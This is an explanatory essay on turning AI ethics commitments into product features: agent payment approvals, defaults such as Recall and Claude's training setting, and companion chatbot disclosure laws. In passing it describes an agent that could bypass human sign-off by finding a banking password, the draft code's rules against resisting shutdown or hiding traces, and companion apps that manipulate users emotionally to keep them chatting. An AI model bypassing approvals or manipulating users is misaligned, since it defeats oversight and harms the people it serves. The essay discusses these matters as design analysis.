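# Implementing ethical commitments in AI products through defaults, disclosures and human sign-off

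## What separates a statement, a signal and an implemented measure

Companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often publish lists of values they intend to follow. These lists overlap a good deal. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 36 of them that found eight recurring themes, including privacy, fairness, transparency and human control of technology. A listed value affects a product's users only once someone builds it into the product, for example as a setting, a notice or a step that a person has to complete. Such features now exist in operating systems, companion chatbots, image generators, police software, hospital messaging, hiring tools and programming assistants. They differ widely in how much they do, and fairly few terms exist for telling them apart.

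| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A published text on what an organisation values or intends, which by itself changes nothing in the product | A web page on which a chatbot company promises to respect privacy |
| Signal | An act or statement by which an organisation tries to make others believe something about it | A "responsible AI" badge on a sales page |
| Implemented measure | A feature of the working product that changes what users or the system can do, see or must do | An email assistant that cannot contact anyone outside the company |
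| Default | The setting that applies when the user or administrator chooses nothing | A chatbot that keeps conversations out of its training data unless the user opts in |
| Disclosure | A notice, label or reminder telling people that AI is involved or what it does with their data | A line under a photograph stating that AI generated it |
| Sign-off | A required step in which a named person approves an AI output or action before it takes effect | A drafted letter that stays in a queue until a caseworker approves it |

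Defaults, disclosures and sign-off are all implemented measures, but they affect people differently. A default decides for everyone who never opens the settings menu, which is usually most users. A disclosure gives readers information but leaves the decision to them. Sign-off halts the system until a person acts. Unlike "statement" and "implemented measure", "signal" describes an act's purpose, so both a policy statement and a working feature can be signals.

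### From a value to a specification

"People stay in control" is among the most common of these values. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required business customers who build on OpenAI's models to "implement meaningful human oversight" as appropriate for the application. An engineer cannot build from that instruction because it could mean either a monthly report to a manager or a button that someone must press before every action.

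Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how they dealt with the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles. The interviewees talked most about privacy and security, where they had concrete requirements to meet. Well-being tended to remain a general hope for the project, with nothing anyone could verify. A basic design choice about human control was whether the system decides or only suggests. One interviewee described a medical system in which clinicians could send a patient on to the next review even when the model had not flagged the patient as high risk.

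Much remains to be decided after that choice. For example, suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its mailbox and bank account, and the agent reads invoices, writes to suppliers and pays them.

Somebody first has to decide which actions need approval. Asking about everything would make the agent pointless, so people usually sort actions by how much harm they can do and how hard they are to undo. The agent may read and draft freely, but it must ask before it pays more than €500, pays an account for the first time, or deletes anything.

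The specification also needs to say who approves the payment. If the employee who gave the agent the task is also allowed to approve it, the step catches mistakes but not fraud. The specification might name a finance manager, and a deputy for days when the manager is away. Both need the authority to refuse without having to justify the delay.

What the manager sees matters at least as much. A box reading "Pay supplier? Yes / No" gives the manager nothing to check, so approving the payment means trusting the agent. A better screen shows the amount, the account number, the original invoice and any difference from earlier invoices. These details should come straight from the records, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made.

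The company also needs a rule for whether the agent pays anyway, cancels, or passes the request to the deputy when no one answers within four hours. If the agent pays anyway, sign-off becomes only a chance for whoever is at their desk to veto the payment. Cancelling keeps the money safer but may lead to late fees, and a company that wants to avoid them will feel pressure to loosen the rule.

Finally, an audit trail, meaning a stored record of who or what did each step, should hold the request, the exact screen shown, the name of the approver, the answer and the time it took. It should also record every change to the €500 limit. One of the CSIRO interviewees wanted such logs to be immutable, so that nobody could tamper with them "after things went wrong". Another saw a routine use for them, since a team could go back to cases where people had overruled the system and compare the results.

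All of this is still only text, and it becomes an implemented measure when the software enforces it on every route to the bank. If the agent can also find the banking password in the mailbox, it can bypass the approval screen. Controls on physical systems can fail too. An interviewee who worked with drones asked what happens when the pilot flicks the disable switch and the aircraft does not react, and observed that "the remote pilot is not always in full control".

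### A detailed statement: Microsoft's draft code

A policy statement can be almost as detailed as a specification and still be a statement. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for MAI, its own family of models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary for organisations that deploy AI, describes the clauses. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its traces from human auditors. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past that point without new authorisation. If it could complete a task only by meaningfully violating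 the code, it should fail the task.

A tester could check several of those clauses. But Microsoft was not using the draft to train any model at the time of publication. The company planned a revised version for late in the year, to guide development from 2027 onwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code would go into training once the consultation ended, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

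The code also covers less than a customer might assume. It applies to MAI models but not to models from other developers that Microsoft only hosts. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, includes an MAI model, and Hennis points out that the code would apply to that model but not to the product around it. Microsoft describes the document as a north star and disclaims any guarantee of present performance. Hennis advises buyers to treat it "as evidence, not as a control", which seems right for now. Training on the code would partly change that, since it would affect how the models tend to behave. A model trained to wait for authorisation will probably wait, but a payment system that rejects unauthorised requests is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

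### Cheap and costly signals

Microsoft released its draft days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls to pace AI development, and Bishop (2026) covered both in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. An outsider cannot tell from the draft's publication alone whether Microsoft was announcing a plan for its engineers or taking a position in a public argument, and it may well have been doing both.

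In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an outsider can learn from such an act. In his example, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Schooling adds nothing to output. An amount *y* of it costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose schooling meets a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

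A less productive applicant who gets the schooling nets 2 − *y\**, which beats a wage of 1 only if *y\** is below 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *y\**/2, which beats 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. So if employers set *y\** anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the schooling, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity. This depends on schooling costing the more productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, it would not distinguish the two groups, however expensive it was.

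A page of AI principles is a cheap signal because it costs a careless firm about as much as a careful one. A lavish ethics conference is not much better, since any rich firm can pay for it. Letting outside auditors read the approval logs takes a careful firm some staff time, but a careless firm has to build the controls it lacks or let the auditors find that they are missing. That makes it a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere organisation would find expensive to copy.

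In Spence's model, schooling was purely a signal because it did nothing for output. Product features usually have a practical effect as well. The approval screen in the invoice example stops bad payments and also looks good in a sales demonstration. A default that keeps conversations out of training data protects users, and it is also a signal because the company gives up data that a less scrupulous rival would want to keep. A feature can legitimately do both, but problems arise when a company puts its effort into the part that buyers see. A polished approval screen will impress a buyer even if the rule behind it releases payments when no one responds within four hours, while a tamper-proof log will impress few buyers until something has gone wrong.

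### Two ways for a promise to come apart

Sociologists described the gap between what organisations declare and what they do long before anyone wrote AI principles. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and offices because regulators, funders and peers expect them. These structures earn legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. When they would interfere with the work, organisations keep the two apart and avoid looking too closely, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

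Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out its own policy. For example, a company promises human approval of payments, but its agent pays without asking. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. A manager answers every approval request, yet as many wrong payments go through as before. Outside pressure can make a company add an approval step far more easily than it can make the step work. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors and watchdogs were making it harder for organisations to ignore their own rules.

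The two gaps require different evidence. Anyone with access to the product can find the first by trying to make a payment without approval. Finding the second requires counting wrong payments with and without the approval step, and companies seldom publish these counts.

Sign-off is especially prone to the second gap because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), where volunteers did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable.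 A person approving AI output is in much the same position. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many actions in a row, can make this worse. The log in the invoice example should therefore record how long each answer took, because a manager who approves forty payments at two seconds each is not reading the invoices.

### Ethics washing, and what principles are good for

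Critics use the term "ethics washing" for talk of ethics that is meant to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the European Commission's expert group on AI, in which he had taken part. He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never permit, and objected that industry-friendly members had got these "red lines" softened into concerns.

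Google's history partly supports the common argument that a published principle gives employees and critics something to hold a firm to. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Because the commitment was public, employees and human rights groups could identify exactly what Google had dropped, but they could not get it restored.

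The reply is strongest where the promise describes something an outsider can check. Microsoft (2023), for example, voluntarily committed to having independent experts test any new, highly capable model of its own for dangerous abilities before release. A journalist can ask who ran those tests and when, but has no comparable question to ask about a promise to "value" human control.

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gives a deeper reason to doubt that principles are enough, one that applies even when everyone acts in good faith. It compares AI development with medicine, because AI principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while AI developers work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users. Medicine also has a long professional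 history that spells out what good conduct means in practice, tested ways of turning principles into daily routine, and licensing boards and courts that can punish doctors who ignore those principles. AI development had little of this. Companies could therefore agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, two companies can both endorse human control when one means a stop button and the other means human approval of every payment.

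The CSIRO interviews support Mittelstadt's point about routine. Sanderson and colleagues found that risk assessments were mostly done once and then forgotten, even for systems that kept learning, and that interviewees lacked tools for applying the principles. Better specifications would help with this, but they would not supply the missing accountability, because a company that writes its own specification can also rewrite it. Accountability requires some outside force, and in the United States the most readily available one is consumer law.

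### When a promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

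No general US statute requires a company to publish AI principles, but any factual claim it makes about its product must be true. The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, concerned a default setting. According to the agency, the company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was already on for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

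The law is easier to enforce against a claim like "off unless you turn it on" because an investigator can compare those words with the software. It is much harder to enforce against "we believe in human control", which a reasonable consumer is unlikely to read as a description of how a product works. Disclaimers like those Microsoft attached to its draft code weaken the case further. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the more it exposes itself to a charge of deception, so its lawyers may prefer vaguer wording. For a first offence, the agency typically obtains only an order, and the company faces heavy fines only if it breaks that order.

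It is not yet clear whether this law will reach the promises of the leading AI developers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations, as part of a probe it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) had broken the story for Axios in *Scoop*, citing a source who said that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The demands also covered marketing materials, according to the account of the Axios story in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The probe may not end in a deception case, because a subpoena only gathers evidence and the FTC can also act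 against unfair practices where a company has promised nothing.

### Five questions for any case

Anyone without the subpoena power to demand a company's internal documents has to work from the product and what the company publishes. Five questions cover most of what they need to find out.

1. **What was promised?** The exact words matter, and so does their date, because companies edit their pages.
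2. **What was built?** The answer should describe the feature as it works in the product on sale, including what happens when the user does nothing.
3. **Who can change it?** It may be the vendor, the customer's administrator, the user or, in a badly designed system, the AI agent itself. A safeguard that an administrator can switch off for a whole company protects that company's employees only as far as the administrator wishes.
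4. **What record does it leave?** A log that only the vendor can read helps the vendor, and a person harmed by a decision may need a copy.
5. **What effect was measured?** A count of notices shown or approvals given establishes that the feature ran. To learn whether it helped, someone has to compare outcomes with and without it, preferably someone who does not sell the product.

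## Privacy defaults: Microsoft Recall and the training setting in Claude

Microsoft and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, have made nearly the same promise about privacy. Microsoft told users of Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable history of the screen, that they were "always in control of what's saved". Anthropic used the words "always in control" about a setting that determines whether it may train its models on a user's chats. Both promises were true in a narrow sense, because users could turn either feature on or off. But Microsoft changed Recall's default from on to off before the first PCs with it went on sale, while Anthropic changed training on users' chats from opt-in to opt-out.

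### Recall goes from on to off

Recall takes snapshots of the screen at regular intervals, and an AI model on the PC analyses them so that the owner can later find a half-remembered web page or slide. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, with a launch date of 18 June, for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers that can run AI models locally. Recall was meant to come with them as a default option, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy*.

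In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft promised to keep Recall's snapshots on the user's own machine, and not to share them with other companies or use them to train the AI on Copilot+ PCs. An icon would show when Windows was saving snapshots. Recall would skip private browsing windows and copy-protected content, and users could pause it, exclude particular apps or delete saved snapshots. Microsoft also repeated an earlier statement that security was its top priority.

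Most of this concerned what Microsoft would do with the screenshots, whereas security researchers were worried about what everyone else could do with them. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that one user of a PC could read another's screenshots without administrator rights, and that Recall did little or nothing to black out sensitive details. Microsoft had described the screenshots as encrypted, but Silicon Republic reported a researcher's finding that the data was unencrypted whenever the user was logged on. Encryption of that kind protects the data if a laptop is stolen while switched off, but not against malware that runs while the owner is working. The UK's data protection regulator also began looking into the feature.

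On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off for anyone who did not choose it. Thurrott's *Microsoft Provides Update on Recall, Addresses Complaints* noted that the set-up screen would now offer clear "Yes" and "No" choices. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before they could search their history. Windows would decrypt snapshots only then. Microsoft also encrypted the search index. Six days later it dropped the public preview planned for 18 June and said volunteer testers would get Recall first.

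By September, Microsoft had added hardware requirements, including disk encryption and a security chip, according to TechPowerUp. It also added a filter meant to keep passwords and card numbers out of the snapshots, and an option to uninstall Recall. Microsoft released the feature generally in April 2025, and in 2026 it remains off until the user turns it on. On a work computer, an administrator can block snapshots but cannot turn them on for an employee. Without that rule, employers could have used Recall to monitor their staff. Administrators of some other products have far more freedom, including those who set the defaults for police report-writing software.

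Microsoft gave something up by turning Recall off by default, because it was a headline feature of the new PCs and many owners would never look for it. That makes the change more convincing than the written commitments, but it is weak evidence of what the company valued in May 2024, since it came only after the criticism. The new default also protects owners better than the people who write to them, because once an owner turns Recall on, it can store a friend's messages without the friend's knowledge. In response, the messaging app Signal added a default of its own in May 2025. Its Windows 11 version marks its window as copy-protected, so Recall doesn't save it unless the user turns that protection off.

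### Claude goes from off to on

Anthropic started with the more protective default. The February 2025 version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) said that the company would not train its models on users' chats unless the chats were flagged for safety review, users had reported the material to the company, or users had explicitly opted in.

Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. It applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the use of Claude Code on those plans. Claude Code is a coding agent, and Anthropic later changed its default for approving actions too. The change did not apply to customers on commercial terms, such as businesses, government bodies and developers who build on Claude.

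Field (2025), in The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, described the pop-up window that existing users saw. It had the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters and a big black "Accept" button. A switch, explained in smaller print and already set to "On", allowed "the use of your chats and coding sessions" for training. The window also had a faint "Not now" button, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*. To refuse, users had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept", as BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explained. Pressing "Accept" therefore confirmed the switch's current setting as well as accepting the new terms, which all users eventually had to do.

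Anthropic first set the deadline for 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that date, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. The setting covered only new and resumed chats, so a person who never came back gave no permission. The preset mattered for people who came back and pressed the black button to get on with their work.

Their choice also determined how long Anthropic kept the data, which was five years if they allowed training and the existing 30 days if they did not. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the company kept chats for five years either way, which contradicts Anthropic's terms.

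Anthropic gave two main reasons for the switch. It said real conversations would help it detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless chats by mistake, and would improve later models at coding, analysis and reasoning. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial pressure across the industry to collect more text from customers, because developers have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can. The researchers read 28 policy documents from six large US developers and concluded that, after Anthropic's switch, all six trained on consumer chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot.

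### Did the screen steer people?

Critics objected to the layout more than to the policy. The Decoder called the layout a dark pattern, an interface design that manipulates people into a choice, and argued that it broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and a switch preset to "On" looks much the same.

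That argument holds only if Anthropic needs consent. The GDPR also lets a company process personal data for a "legitimate interest", provided that people's rights do not outweigh it. Anthropic cited such an interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society", according to Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a report for a project that tracks changes to online terms. If regulators accepted this legal basis, the preset switch would not by itself make the training unlawful. But the pop-up would then be a way to object, and it would be misleading to say that people who clicked through it had agreed.

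Anthropic has published no figures that would show whether the layout changed many decisions. The closest evidence comes from cookie banners. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments in which volunteers visited eight made-up news sites. The consent requests used every combination of three design tricks: a preset choice, visual emphasis on one option, and extra steps for anyone who wanted the other. Tricks that favoured agreeing made little difference, because most people agreed to everything anyway. When the researchers reversed the tricks to favour privacy, the preset and the extra steps led more people to refuse.

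If Claude users behaved in the same way, many would have seen a plainer screen and still clicked to accept without thinking. If the switch had been preset to "Off", the same clicks would have been refusals. The switch's default position therefore matters more than the size or colour of the button.

### The setting in 2026

The switch is now in Claude's privacy menu under "Help Improve our AI models". According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning it off keeps new chats out of training and stops Anthropic from using stored ones in future training runs. Turning it off does not affect runs that have already started or finished models. Anthropic may still use chats flagged by its safety systems to train its safety models.

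Anthropic says it separates chats from the user's ID before using them and may keep the de-identified data for up to five years. Its *How long do you store my data?* adds that the company removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days and will not use them to train future models. Anthropic does not use incognito chats for training, whatever the user's setting.

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, along with a log of changes, so anyone can check what it promised and when. In its July 2026 entry, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* assures users that the company's commitments haven't changed and that they can control whether their conversations improve its models. Users also had that control in early 2025, when the default was the opposite. A promise of control is compatible with either default, so users learn very little from it about what will happen to their data if they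 do nothing.

### Why defaults stick

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort, even if that only means finding the right menu. People may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows the product better than they do. And once an option feels like the status quo, giving it up feels like a loss, which people tend to weigh more heavily than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Changing the default on Claude's pop-up took a single tap, but the wording ("You can help improve Claude") made the recommendation explicit.

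The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries and found that far more people were registered as donors where the law presumed consent. Because countries differ in many other ways, they also ran an online experiment with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% chose to donate. In a second group, told that residents were donors unless they declined, 82% did. Changing the answer took one click in both groups, so effort can explain little of the gap. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. Among these volunteers, the opt-out default therefore led to nearly the same donation rate as requiring a choice, while the opt-in default led to a much lower one.

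*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the yes-or-no choices, an option was on average about 27 percentage points more popular when it was the default. The results varied a great deal. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

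Such averages may be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing, though they urged caution because the results varied so much. But in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a collection of more than 200 studies of nudges in general, meaning changes to how choices are presented that leave the options unchanged. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04 after their correction.

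Defaults do better after this correction than most nudges. They belong to a group that Maier and colleagues call "structure" interventions, for which the corrected estimate was 0.12, or 0.23 when the analysis used only the most precise result from each study. Both intervals ran from zero to above 0.4, so the evidence was inconclusive, whereas for nudges that only provide information it clearly favored no average effect. The group also includes other kinds of intervention, so these estimates do not isolate the effect of defaults. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original analysis. Its co-authors included Daniel Goldstein, who had worked on the organ donation study.

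For AI training settings, there is now evidence less affected by publication bias. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites to see which carried a request that AI companies not train on their content. Site owners can set this opt-out themselves, but web platforms and hosting firms often set it for them. The opt-out was present on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites when the vendor had it on by default, and on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Vendors attract different customers, which may explain some of the gap, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to customers' preferences alone. This default protected content from training, and it stayed in place just as reliably as defaults that favour the company collecting the data.

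### One feature, a million users

A simple calculation shows how the same users can produce opposite results. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 30% would allow training if they thought about it and the rest would refuse. Suppose also that only 10% of each group ever open the settings menu, and that those who do choose what they want. These percentages are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

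| How the company asks | Users with training on | On against their wishes | Off against their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (off unless changed) | 30,000 | 0 | 270,000 |
| Opt-out (on unless changed) | 930,000 | 630,000 | 0 |
| Everyone must answer, no preset | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |

The company could truthfully report that 93% of users "allow" training under the opt-out version and that 97% "decline" under the opt-in version, but both figures would be weak evidence of what people want. The number of users who allow training differs by 900,000 between the two versions, which is exactly the number who never touch the setting. The two numbers would match whatever share of users favoured training. If half of all users made a choice, 150,000 would allow training under opt-in and 650,000 under opt-out, and the gap would shrink to 500,000.

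On this reasoning, the average gap of 27 points in the experiments would mean that about 73% of participants made a real choice. Lawenda's gap of at least 58 points would put the figure for website owners at 42% or less. The comparison is rough because the calculation ignores people who change their minds when they see a default. But it makes sense that volunteers shown a question engage with it more than people who would have to find it in a menu.

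### When a default makes the choice for the user

Any setting that people can leave alone needs a default, and a good one saves them time. A default respects people's choice best when it matches what most of them would pick if they had to answer, as the opt-out version did in the organ donation experiment. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has published a comparable figure for its users. The terms that AI companies offer business customers are a partial substitute. King and colleagues found that developers typically protect those customers' data by leaving it out of training by default. Businesses often have trade secrets and legal duties that private users lack, but they also have lawyers who read the terms.

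The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. Someone who would have liked Recall but never turned it on loses some searchable history and can start at any time. If a person who would have refused training misses the switch, they can stop future use of their chats but cannot remove them from a model already trained on them. When one mistake is much harder to undo, there is a good case for the default that avoids it, even if a modest majority would have opted in.

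The best argument for Anthropic's choice is that few people would bother to opt in, even if they had no objection, because everyone benefits from better safety systems while each user's chats add almost nothing. An opt-in sample might also leave out the kinds of conversation that safety systems most need to learn from. Many people accept presumed consent for organ donation, which raises a similar problem. King and colleagues nonetheless want lawmakers to require opt-in for training on chats.

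Anthropic's pop-up interrupted every user anyway, so its default can't be defended on the usual grounds that it spares people a decision. "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size, with neither preselected, would also have taken one tap. Microsoft had put that kind of choice on Recall's set-up screen a year earlier. With such buttons, Anthropic would probably have collected fewer chats, but it would have had a much stronger claim that the users who wrote them had agreed.

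## Reminders in companion chatbots that the user is talking to a machine

Unlike a default such as Recall's, a notice works only if someone reads it and then thinks or acts differently. Yet notices are the main way of meeting one of the most widely shared commitments in AI ethics, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, included this commitment in the AI principles it adopted in 2019. A California law that took effect the same year forbids using a bot to mislead people about its identity to sell them something or influence their vote.

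Both texts concern people who might mistake a bot for a human. New York and California have since applied the same remedy to companion chatbots, AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Most users of these chatbots have chosen to talk to a machine, so they already know what the notice tells them.

### Attachment to a known machine

Companion chatbots have reached teenagers quickly. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, reported a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Some adult users become dependent. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a research review, describes a survey of 123 people who used the companion app Replika. Those who viewed the relationship more positively also showed more signs of dependence, including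 withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups about companion chatbots, so they were probably more attached than the average user.

Several deaths made the issue urgent for lawmakers. In *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), Kevin Roose of The New York Times described a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. According to Roose, the boy became attached to the chatbot even though he knew it was not a person, and a line above every chat reminded users that the characters' words were made up. One death can't show how such reminders affect users in general. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors, AlgeriaTech reported.

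### What New York and California require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Both laws exempt customer service bots.

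| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the notice | Every user | Known minors, and other users if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human |
| When it first appears | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough | No fixed moment |
| How often it repeats | At least every three hours | At least every three hours, for known minors only |
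| What it adds for minors | Nothing | A suggestion to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Self-harm | The chatbot must detect signs of it and refer the user to crisis services | The operator must have a protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services, and must publish details |
| Who can act | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, who can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

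An adult in New York who talks to a companion for two hours every evening will see the notice once a day, but not the three-hour repeat. In California the same adult may see no notice at all, because few people would mistake an app sold as an AI girlfriend for a human. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) observed that SB 243 does not explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test, and suggested that cautious companies give the notice anyway. Neither law defines how long a user must pause before the three-hour clock restarts.

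An earlier version of California's bill went further. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill as it stood in July 2025 would have required reminders for every user. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Neither provision was in the bill the governor signed in October.

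The wording of the notice also matters. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, reported that New York's notice must tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. A user can accept that and still believe that the chatbot cares about them, and this second belief arguably does more to sustain an attachment.

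### What the user sees

Companies give these notices in several ways, and the position of the words affects how likely anyone is to read them.

Character.AI has long shown a permanent disclaimer in the chat window. In December 2024, after the first lawsuits against it, the company announced that it would reword the disclaimer to make clearer that the character is an AI, not a real person, and that users should treat its words as fiction. It also introduced a notification for users who had spent an hour on the site in one session. The disclaimer has the advantage of always being visible, but regular users soon stop noticing it because it never changes.

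ChatGPT's identity notice is easier to miss. A screenshot published in 2026 by WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee, shows a line at the foot of the home screen stating that users accept terms and conditions by messaging ChatGPT, "an AI chatbot". Another permanent line, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", warns about accuracy. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questioned whether that warning was enough to protect users who come to see the chatbot as a person. In August 2025 OpenAI began asking users in long sessions, through a pop-up, whether it was a good time for a break. Users could dismiss it with one tap. The pop-up did not include a reminder that the user was talking to a machine, which SB 243 requires for minors.

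A chatbot can also give the notice in its own messages. The user is already looking there, but this relies on the model to produce the notice, and a role-playing character may insist that it is human below a line identifying it as a machine.

The rest of a chatbot's design can influence users more than any of these notices. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, professionals compared Replika with Wysa, a mental health chatbot. Many thought Wysa carried little risk of emotional dependence because it seemed machine-like, and one called its responses "impersonal". They worried more about Replika, which seemed more humanlike. One participant said they could have used it all night. The study collected opinions and did not measure dependence, but Wysa's stiffness may have reminded users in every reply that it was a machine, rather than in the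 single sentence of a pop-up.

Some apps also work against their own reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye. Tactics such as making users feel guilty and hinting that they would miss out significantly increased engagement. An app can therefore suggest a break, as the law requires, and then have its character pressure the user to stay.

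### What experiments on disclosure have found

A reminder could help in at least three ways: by correcting a user's belief that the chatbot is human, by reminding a user who already knows it is a machine, or by interrupting a long session. The evidence is best for correcting the false belief.

Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot. The disclosure had this effect because customers would otherwise probably have assumed they were talking to a person.

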